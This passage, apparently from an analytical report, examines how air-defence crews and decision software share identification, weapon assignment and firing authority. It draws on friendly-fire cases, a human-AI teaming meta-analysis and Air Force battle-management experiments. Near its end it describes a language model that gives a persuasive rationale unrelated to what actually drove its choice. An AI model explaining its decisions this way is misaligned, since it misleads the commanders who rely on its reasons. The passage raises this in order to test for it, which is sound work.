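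The crew on watch did not know that IFF was not working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding of "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. In terms of the invented example, the crew believed it was in the 91% case when it was in or near the 33% case.

A lack of shared practice made these faults harder to overcome. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. According to Air Force Times, the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air defence briefing prepared by the carrier's air wing, and the briefing did not reach every unit.

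The aircraft took off at about 5 p.m. Link 16 failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected, and the strike group reassigned some of the attacking jets to defence. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to raise his concerns. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The display showed the two remaining Super Hornets as "unknown". The crew then mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile, and the Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m.

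The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed may have done more harm than any one fault. It implied that any aircraft still in the air must be an enemy, which set the starting odds of a hostile aircraft so high that later evidence could hardly lower them. The crew could have tested this belief without a working radar or IFF set by comparing how many aircraft the carrier had launched with how many it had recovered.

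The strike group had evidence of the mistake at the time. At 11.25 p.m., its legal officer saw friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators' view that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly.

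According to Breaking Defense (2025), the investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They thought he could have understood and made up for the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral Wikoff, accepted some responsibility, saying he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

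In the Gettysburg case, the machine misled the crew by failing without a warning that reached them, and the crew neglected evidence that could have corrected the error. Readers cannot divide the blame more precisely because the Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions. The Vincennes inquiry published a minute-by-minute timeline comparing the system's data with the crew's reports, but press accounts of the Gettysburg report contain nothing as detailed.

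### Two kinds of bias and how to check for them

The crews of the two cruisers made different errors. Besides automation bias, crews are prone to confirmation bias, which leads people to notice and accept evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount the rest. Confirmation bias better describes the error on the Vincennes, where operators kept the F-14 label even though their own screens contradicted it. Relying more on the machine would probably have helped them. According to Breaking Defense, investigators found that the Gettysburg's crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This suggests automation bias, although the crew's expectation that no friendly aircraft remained in the air must also have influenced what it saw.

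A general instruction to "question the system" could therefore have helped the Gettysburg's crew but not the Vincennes's, who needed to look at the system again. A better rule for both crews would be to trace each piece of evidence to the measurement behind it and check that the sensor was working at the time.

Both diagnoses are interpretations made after an accident. Investigators do not usually study crews who held the same expectations and were right, so one cannot tell from these cases how often either bias leads to a wrong identification. The medical specialists in the Vincennes inquiry arrived after the formal hearings closed, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and distortion "may have" played a major role.

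Still, the cases suggest some easy checks. The simplest is to query an aircraft that the crew already knows to be friendly. If it does not answer, silence from an unknown aircraft is very weak evidence of its identity until someone finds the fault. A crew can do this at the start of a watch and repeat it every few minutes, and the result belongs on the same screen as the identity labels. On the Gettysburg, a failed test would have shown the crew that a missing reply was not a reliable sign of a hostile aircraft.

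Designers can also show where a label came from and whether later evidence has supported it. The Vincennes's display could have shown beside "F-14" that the identity came from one Mode II reply, that an operator had entered it by hand and that no later query had produced the same reply. A label that nothing has supported for a minute or so could revert to "unknown". It should not revert to "assumed hostile", because that would treat a lack of evidence as a sign of hostility. Wrong status information did less harm than wrong recommendations in the 1990 air defence experiment, which is another reason to show the facts behind a label.

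When a crew consults another unit, asking "What do you have at this position?" draws out that unit's own measurement, whereas "We have an F-14 at 20 miles, do you agree?" invites it to repeat the label. The Vincennes had announced an F-14 before hearing any assessment from the Sides, whose captain deferred to the supposedly better ship. A standing rule that any unit must report a conflicting identification, however modest its equipment, would have removed his reason for staying silent.

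These checks take seconds that a crew under attack may not have. The crew of the Vincennes had time to look at a height read-out but probably not to investigate a stray IFF reply. Crews therefore need to finish the slower checks, such as testing the interrogator and counting aircraft as they return to the carrier, before an unknown track comes close.

### Kuwait, 2 March 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the US war against Iran. CENTCOM (2026), the US command responsible for the region, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake at 7.03 a.m. local time on 2 March, while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. Ryan reported in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*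 that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident.

The term "air defences" can cover fighters as well as ground batteries such as Patriot. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* notes that CENTCOM's first statement did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft. That statement is therefore not evidence that a Patriot crew fired.

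Press reports instead point to a Kuwaiti fighter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. CENTCOM declined to comment on this because of the investigation. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, described a single F/A-18 that fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed the Journal's account but could not confirm it independently. The magazine's and the Journal's accounts agree, but both may rest on the same early findings, so they may not be independent.

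*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes a later claim from Iran. In an interview broadcast on Iranian state television on 17 June, three men with their faces obscured said they had flown two F-5 fighters to attack an American base in Kuwait, and that their intrusion caused the confusion. CENTCOM had mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft on the first day, so an intrusion is credible. But the pilots could not have known from their cockpits why someone else fired at the F-15s, and they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

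Neither government appears to have published the findings of an investigation, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether a machine gave the shooter wrong information, the shooter misread it, or both lacked data. Investigators would need to establish whether anyone queried the F-15s by IFF and got a reply, whether the Kuwaiti units had the American flight plan, and who first called the jets hostile. If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the losses may come from a single misidentification of the group rather than three separate errors. The pilot would also have made that decision in a cockpit, so the lessons for a battery crew would concern the air picture shared by the pilot and the ground controllers more than the design of a Patriot console.

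## Ranking threats and choosing a response

When several hostile tracks approach at once, a crew has to decide which threats matter most and which defender should engage each one. These decisions depend on each other. The crew may hold fire on a missile heading for a vital target if no interceptor can reach it in time, and may engage a lesser threat if the launcher that can stop it is not needed for a more serious one.

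### Three threats and two interceptors

In a hypothetical example, three missiles are heading for an airfield, a radar site and a town. The battery has two interceptors left, one on its northern launcher and one on its southern launcher. Each missile will destroy its target unless an interceptor stops it, and the two interceptors have different chances of stopping each missile because they launch from different positions.

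| Missile heading for | North's chance of stopping it | South's chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Airfield | 90% | 80% |
| Radar | 80% | 50% |
| Town | 70% | 30% |

The commander gives each place a value, and the software looks for the plan that saves the most value on average:

expected value saved = sum of (value of each place × chance of stopping its missile)

If both interceptors target the airfield missile, it has a 2% chance of surviving (10% × 20%), so the chance of stopping it is 98%.

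Three commanders might set different priorities. The first wants to keep aircraft flying and values the airfield at 10, the radar at 6 and the town at 4. The second puts civilians first and values the town at 10, the airfield at 6 and the radar at 4. The third believes that losing the airfield would mean losing the campaign, and raises the airfield's value to 100.

| Plan | Air operations first | Civilians first | Airfield at all costs |
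|---|---|---|---|
| North to radar, South to airfield | 12.8 (best) | 8.0 | 84.8 |
| North to town, South to airfield | 10.8 | 11.8 (best) | 82.8 |
| North to airfield, South to radar | 12.0 | 7.4 | 93.0 |
| Both to airfield | 9.8 | 5.9 | 98.0 (best) |

None of the three commanders ranks any of the five other plans first. The first commander leaves the town undefended, the second leaves the radar undefended, and the third leaves both.

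A correct ranking of threats can lead to a poor assignment of weapons. The first commander's best plan sends South, the weaker interceptor, to the airfield, even though the airfield is the most valuable place, and North to the radar. This works because South is nearly as good as North against the airfield missile but much worse against the radar missile. A crew working down a ranked list of threats would probably send North to the airfield and South to the radar, which saves only 12.0.

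With two interceptors and three missiles there are nine plans, which a person could compare on paper, but with eight interceptors and ten missiles there are 100 million, so crews need software for the search. The software accounts only for what someone has put into the formula, and this formula gives no value to saving an interceptor for a second wave.

### Why there is no answer key

Whether an aircraft is friendly is a matter of fact, even when the crew doesn't know the answer. But no response to a threat is the right one until someone has set priorities, such as whether a radar is worth more than a town, and sensors can't measure those.

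The outcome does not show whether a plan was sound either. Under the first commander's best plan, both interceptors succeed 64% of the time (80% × 80%). Even with this sound plan, the commander loses the airfield, the radar or both more than one time in three, and loses the town every time.

Testers can check a recommendation's arithmetic and compare its predicted impact points and interception chances with recorded engagements and test shots, but they can check its value judgements only by asking the commander. The crew therefore has to base its trust in a recommendation on understanding the reasons for it and seeing that it agrees with the commander's intent (what the commander wants the defence to achieve).

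A recommendation can be calculated correctly and still go against that intent. Suppose the software values the airfield at 10 because of the aircraft parked there, but they left an hour ago. An operator who sees only "South to airfield, North to radar" has no way to notice the error, while one who also sees "airfield: 10, aircraft on the ground" may remember the departure and question the value.

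A displayed confidence figure is harder to interpret here than at the identification stage. Tests can check an "80% chance of interception", but "92% confidence in this plan" has no clear meaning because it mixes uncertainty about the missiles with a judgement about what is worth saving. Designers could instead show what would change the recommendation. For the first commander, the recommended plan remains the best unless North's chance against the radar missile falls below about 67% or the town's value rises above about 6.9. An operator can compare both thresholds with what he knows.

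### Three ways to share the choice

In one design, the machine ranks the threats or the possible responses and a person chooses. The operator sees the alternatives and can use information that the software lacks, such as a phoned report that a town has been evacuated. The choice between defending a radar and defending the town is also made by someone who can be held accountable for it.

This design takes the most time. A list of threats can also lead the crew to assign interceptors from the top down, which gave the worse plan in the example, so software should rank complete plans instead. If the software shows only a few plans, the operator cannot choose one that it left out. A crew that always accepts the first item is no longer choosing, even though the record will show a human choice.

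The US Navy set up its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, and used it to study how to help people do their share of this work. An early paper co-written by Kowalski describes the test bed, which used six workstations to simulate the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The early results came from ten team runs.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that existing displays served experienced officers poorly in baseline tests. The TADMUS prototype supported officers both in recognising a familiar pattern and responding as experience suggests, and in building an explanation that accounts for the evidence. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the goal as reducing mismatches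 between how officers think and how the system presents information.

Later papers from the programme reported that the displays and the accompanying training improved performance under stress, but the displays' designers also ran the evaluation, and the equipment is now 30 years old. TADMUS is more useful today for its method of studying how crews decide before building an aid for them.

In a second design, the machine recommends one plan and gives its reasons. This is faster because the operator checks one plan instead of comparing several, and the reasons show what to check. If the display shows "South to airfield because North is needed at the radar", the operator can ask whether the radar still matters.

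The operator may also reject sound advice because it looks unfamiliar. A crew that has learned to protect the most important place with its best launcher will want to swap the two interceptors. The swap cuts the airfield's risk from 20% to 10% but raises the radar's from 20% to 50%. Showing the crew these four percentages would give it a reason not to swap, which an instruction alone does not provide.

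Operators can also make the opposite mistake and approve a recommendation without reviewing it. After 50 sensible recommendations, an operator may accept the next one without noticing that it leaves the town undefended. Having the machine give its reasons may not prevent this, because an explanation can make advice more persuasive even when the advice is wrong. Designers could make the display list every place the plan leaves undefended, so that the operator sees the plan's main drawback without having to look for it.

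In the third design, people set the priorities beforehand and the machine applies them. The commander can spend hours setting them, consult lawyers and civilian authorities, and sign the result. During the attack, the software applies the same priorities to every missile within seconds, however tired the crew is.

The weakness of this design is that the situation may change after the commander sets the values. For example, the aircraft may leave the airfield, or refugees may arrive in the town. Values that seem reasonable can also lead to choices the commander would reject. With the first commander's values, the software would save two radars (12) over one airfield (10), which may not be what the commander meant. Staff can find such problems by testing the values against many invented attacks and showing the commander the resulting plans. They can also give each value an expiry time and have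 the software refer the decision to a person when the two best plans score closely.

In *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, a presentation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Couch and Miller (2025) propose that people supervise lower-level decisions and take full part in higher-level ones. They argue that a human cannot be "in the loop" of a single decision while AI speeds it up, because they define "in the loop" as taking part in every phase, from observing to acting.

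The presentation uses aircraft identification as its example. The machine handles the sensors, combines their data and recommends an identity, and the pilot makes the final identification. The display shows how strongly each sensor supports "friend" or "enemy" and how much remains unknown, so the pilot can see when sensors conflict. Under the same split in weapon assignment, the commander would set the values and the software would pair interceptors with missiles. The presentation proposes this arrangement but gives no test results for it.

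### When a person and a machine do worse together

All three designs assume that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested that assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

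| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

A person and a machine working together usually beat the person alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one study in the collection, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the pair 69%. When the task was classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the machine.

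Adding an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference to the pairs' performance. Results varied greatly between experiments, so explanations may still help in some cases. But a supplier who adds them to a decision aid still has to show that crews decide better with them.

Weapon assignment is a choice among fixed options, the kind of task in which human-machine pairs tended to do worse than the better partner alone. But the experiments' participants included doctors, students and online workers, few of whom would have faced anything like an air attack. The experiments also end in mid-2023, so they do not cover the latest AI systems. A more basic limit is that every experiment needed a way to score the answers, so the findings apply most directly to the parts of the choice that testers can score, such as estimating whether an interceptor will hit. They don't show whether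 people or machines would set better priorities.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues think better results might have come from giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it was clearly better. Only three of the experiments divided the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss. Dividing tasks this way suits air defence well, because software is clearly better at searching through plans and the commander has the authority to decide how to value them, but the evidence for this approach is still weak.

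### The Air Force's experiments of 2025 and 2026

The closest recent military tests are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, combined several tools. The results below come from Air Force officers and press releases, and no outside group appears to have checked them.

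| Experiment | What the tools did | Speed claimed | Quality claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Helped with planning | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Error rates similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generated courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
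| MASH, May 2026 | Categorised objects, matched capabilities to them and generated courses of action | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and generated courses of action | No figure | No figure |

DASH 2 is the most relevant to weapon assignment. Its tools gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons for each target, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, whose reporter watched part of the event. The scenario was an air attack on an enemy, but the available weapons included Army missile defence batteries and Navy destroyers. Henley writes in an Air Force press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the final runs compared people working with and without the tools. The Air Force's 711th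 Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork.

The speed figures for this event differ widely. Colonel Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Comparing eight seconds with 16 minutes gives a factor of 120. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the number of options per second and calculated a factor of 400. These figures measure different things, so readers should check what each one measures before quoting it.

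How well a tool ranks its options may matter far more than how many it produces. Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the solutions for a single problem, so in practice people will see only the top few.

Major General Claude, an officer on the programme, told reporters that not all the options in DASH 2 were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a tool that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An error like this is easy to miss because the weapon would be a good choice on a clear day. Ohlund estimated that a single correction would have raised one tool's valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

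In DASH 3, the best tool's courses of action were 97% viable and tactically valid, while people reached 48% and took about 19 minutes, Ohlund says in another Air Force release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley). The release does not say who scored the plans, what counted as valid, or whether the scorers knew which plans came from a machine. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) says only that the Air Force evaluated them. Without an answer key, the meaning of the 97% depends on those details. A plan might count as valid because the aircraft have enough fuel to fly it, or because an experienced commander would approve it.

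The comparison also put the people at a disadvantage. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and put them under pressure. The participants had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand, while the company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A fair test would give people the same prepared data, perhaps as a short reference card, and include problems from their own specialism. The 97% is also the best result among several tools, and the top scorer in one test tends to score lower in the next.

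The simulation also did not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the best tool would have avoided the cloud error from DASH 2.

The DASH 3 figures compare machines with people but do not include results for the two working together. If the machine really was better, the review of 106 experiments suggests that human checking could make the results worse. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 plans, of which 97 are valid, and rejects all three bad ones but also 5% of the good ones. The reviewer would lose about five good plans to remove three bad ones. That may be worthwhile if a bad plan could kill people and good plans are plentiful, but the Air Force would need to measure the trade-off.

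Participants' trust grew during DASH 3, according to Henley. One lieutenant was sceptical at first but came to see the tools' output as a good starting point, and some of it as "about 80% solutions". Battle managers in DASH 2 found that the reasons beside the rankings gave them more confidence. Neither account shows whether participants trusted good recommendations more than bad ones.

The evidence that MASH sped up work comes mainly from one captain quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. He said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool it could complete five or six. A week of practice may explain part of the gain. DASH 1 had a similar weakness. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* describes a baseline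 run with existing tools, followed by a similar scenario with the new ones. Practice cannot cut a task from minutes to seconds, but it could account for smaller gains. Having some crews use the new tools first would separate the effect of practice from that of the tools.

MASH also joined three tools from different companies into a chain. If each tool is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chain is right only 73% of the time. Testers would therefore need to score the final plan as well as the validity of each tool.

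The July 2026 experiment came closer to reproducing the difficulty of this stage. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios while the crew was working. Ohlund said that future tests would require decisions "when there is no perfect answer". A single percentage of valid plans will be a poor measure for such tests. The organisers could instead ask several commanders to state their priorities before the run, then have each of them judge the plans without knowing who or what produced them. If the commanders disagree about a plan, that shows the choice depends on priorities.

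### Language models as advisers

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and write plans in ordinary language. It could read a commander's written intent directly, which older weapon assignment software cannot do, and explain a recommendation in words. Apparently, no one has published a test of one as an adviser to an air defence crew.

The Air Force experiments provide only indirect evidence about language models. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH 3, but warned that language models may not know military jargon and acronyms. Henley's release does not identify which tools used language models, so it is unclear whether the 97% figure describes one.

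In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, compares language models to junior lieutenants whom a commander has to keep evaluating. He proposes judging the models on character (whether their output fits military norms), competence (whether they stay accurate under pressure) and control (whether people can understand, check and override them). He scores several models by applying his own weights to results from an existing set of tests, and finds that the models differ considerably but none is perfect.

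His work is about advising senior leaders and includes no trial with a crew. Air University Press accepted it in May 2025, so newer models have since overtaken the ones he compared. The weights also have the same problem as the values in the missile example, because a commander who cared more about accuracy and less about transparency could rank the models differently.

Perry calls the models' reasoning untraceable, which is a serious drawback at a stage where trust depends on knowing the reasons for a choice. A conventional assignment program can show the values and probabilities that produced its plan, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A language model can give a convincing explanation about protecting the radar even if its choice was determined by something else, such as the order in which the prompt listed the threats.

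A safer arrangement would have the language model propose values based on the commander's written intent, have the commander check them before an attack, and leave conventional software to assign interceptors to missiles. Testers could reword the intent without changing its meaning, reorder the threats or rename the town, and see whether the values change. If any of these edits moves an interceptor from one missile to another, the crew should not rely on the model's explanation, even if it sounds sensible.

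## Authorising fire

However a crew and its machine choose a response, the firing mode determines whether a person or the machine launches the interceptor, and what happens if no person acts in time.

### Firing modes and who may change them

| Mode | How a launch comes about | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator picks the target and gives the launch command | No shot |
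| Consent | The machine prepares the engagement and launches after the operator approves | No shot |
| Veto | The machine launches by itself unless an operator stops it | A shot |
| Automatic within preset limits | The machine launches at every track that meets conditions someone set beforehand | A shot at every track inside the limits |

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the engagement. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), an operator can also intervene briefly after launch by aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on and off with Patriot for more than 35 years.

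The veto and automatic modes overlap in practice, because the system fires automatically if nobody has time to use the veto. Preset limits can restrict automatic fire by type of target, sector, height, period and number of interceptors. A battery can therefore fire automatically at ballistic missiles while waiting for approval to fire at aircraft.

The crew operates the firing-mode switch, but commanders decide which settings the crew may use. US doctrine adds a separate instruction, the weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Because the status instructs the crew while the firing mode controls the machine, the two can conflict. A battery left in automatic mode under weapons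 hold may fire a shot that its commander has forbidden.

Commanders should decide beforehand who may switch a battery between veto and consent, and when. In quiet periods, any operator can be allowed to switch to consent, the more cautious mode, while only a commander can switch back to veto. During a missile attack, however, switching to consent can let missiles through. Everyone who gives orders to the battery also needs to see its current mode. One of the deaths described below followed from an order by someone who either did not know the mode or had forgotten it.

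### Why commanders settle most of the trust beforehand

When a system fires unless its crew vetoes the engagement, the crew can rarely adjust its trust in the software from track to track. The important judgement therefore comes when a commander selects the mode and has to estimate how often the software will be right about future tracks.

A simple comparison shows what the estimate involves. Let p be the share of tracks inside the limits that really are hostile, H the harm if an attacker gets through, and F the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the only alternative is to hold fire, automatic fire does less harm when

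p × H > (1 − p) × F

In the invented identification example, 91% of "hostile" labels are right when the IFF interrogator works, or about ten right for every wrong one. Automatic fire is then the better choice unless the commander considers a friendly loss more than ten times as bad as a missed attacker. If the interrogator breaks, only a third of the labels are right, and automatic fire makes sense only if a missed attacker is at least twice as bad as a friendly loss.

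The mode and its limits are the same in both cases, but a radio fault has made a defensible setting reckless. A commander who authorises automatic fire should therefore state the conditions that end the authorisation, such as a failed interrogator test, a lost data link or the return of friendly aircraft. The comparison is crude, since it assumes that every interceptor hits and leaves out the possibility of a human check.

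Patriot's history shows how a commander can trust a system more than the evidence justifies. Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, and the United States would have accepted very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely.

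When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in that war, but the Army emerged confident in the mode and kept using it. Hawley criticises the mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few opportunities for an operator to influence an engagement once it was under way.

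### Five engagements in 20 seconds

Suppose a system under veto has started five engagements at once. The supervisor has 20 seconds before the launches and needs 8 seconds to review each track. That is enough time to review only two, so the other three engagements go ahead unreviewed.

Suppose that four of the five tracks are attacking missiles and the fifth is a friendly jet that the software has mislabelled. The supervisor picks tracks to review at random and has a 40% chance of reviewing the jet. The supervisor recognises the jet nine times out of ten when reviewing it and never rejects a real missile.

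| Arrangement | Missiles engaged, on average (of 4) | Chance of firing at the jet |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for every track | 1.6 | 4% |
| Veto | 4 | 64% |
| Automatic, no review | 4 | 100% |
| Automatic for three ballistic missiles, consent for the other two tracks | 4 | 10% |

Requiring the supervisor's consent before firing protects the jet but leaves more than half of the missiles unopposed. If the system fires unless the supervisor vetoes it, it stops as many missiles as under fully automatic fire, but still fires at the jet in almost two-thirds of cases. If the supervisor had the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues gave for rejecting a Patriot engagement, they could review only one track, and the chance of firing at the jet would rise to 82%.

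A second supervisor would allow four reviews and cut the chance under veto to 28%, if the two agreed beforehand who takes which tracks. Three supervisors could review all five. Software could also put the track with the weakest evidence at the top of the list, though this fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification.

The mixed arrangement in the last row does best because someone sorted the threats in advance, leaving the supervisor time to judge the doubtful ones. Its success depends entirely on correct sorting. If the software classifies the jet as a ballistic missile, the system will fire at it without human approval, and something similar happened in 2003.

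### The Patriot shootings of 2003

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two were fratricides that killed three aircrew. Hawley's 2017 essay loosely calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", but the 2007 breakdown is accurate.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. It also counted a third fratricide incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Hawley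 leaves this incident out because he counts only those in which Patriot fired.

Two of the 11 shots were wrong, and the Army considered that 18% rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Crews and machines together would have had to spare about 99.998% of friendly flights to bring the expected number of wrong shots below one in a war of that size. The Board similarly noted that even very unlikely failures could lead to fratricide among so many aircraft.

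The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected it. The battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

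After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This created a hidden trap:

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What follows if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No shot |
| Automatic | Standby | No shot |
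| Automatic | Changed from standby to ready | The system fires at any track it has selected |

In early April, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Because there was no missile to intercept, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

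Hawley had written in his 2007 report that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the later account, the original track came from interference, not an aircraft, which affects the remedy. Better rules for telling aircraft from missiles might have saved the Tornado, but they would not have removed a track created by interference. Checking against a second radar that did not show the track might have led to its removal.

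Hawley's explanation also differs in emphasis from the official one. A December 2004 Washington Post report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a military investigation that traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and called it hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, also said he did not hold the young men responsible.

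### How the causes combined

US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The RAF's board of inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors.

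The sequence began with Patriot's classification rules. Engineers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The criteria also included the lack of an IFF reply, so when the crew queried the track and got no reply, they probably counted the same evidence twice.

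Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It suspected a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely. Loading them might not have prevented it, however, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

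The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had the resolve to fix it.

The battery also lacked links that might have exposed the mistake. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. According to the Defense Science Board, this isolation was common. Commanders tended to assume that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and naval ships routinely shared and matched their tracks, but the links and software to do this did not exist.

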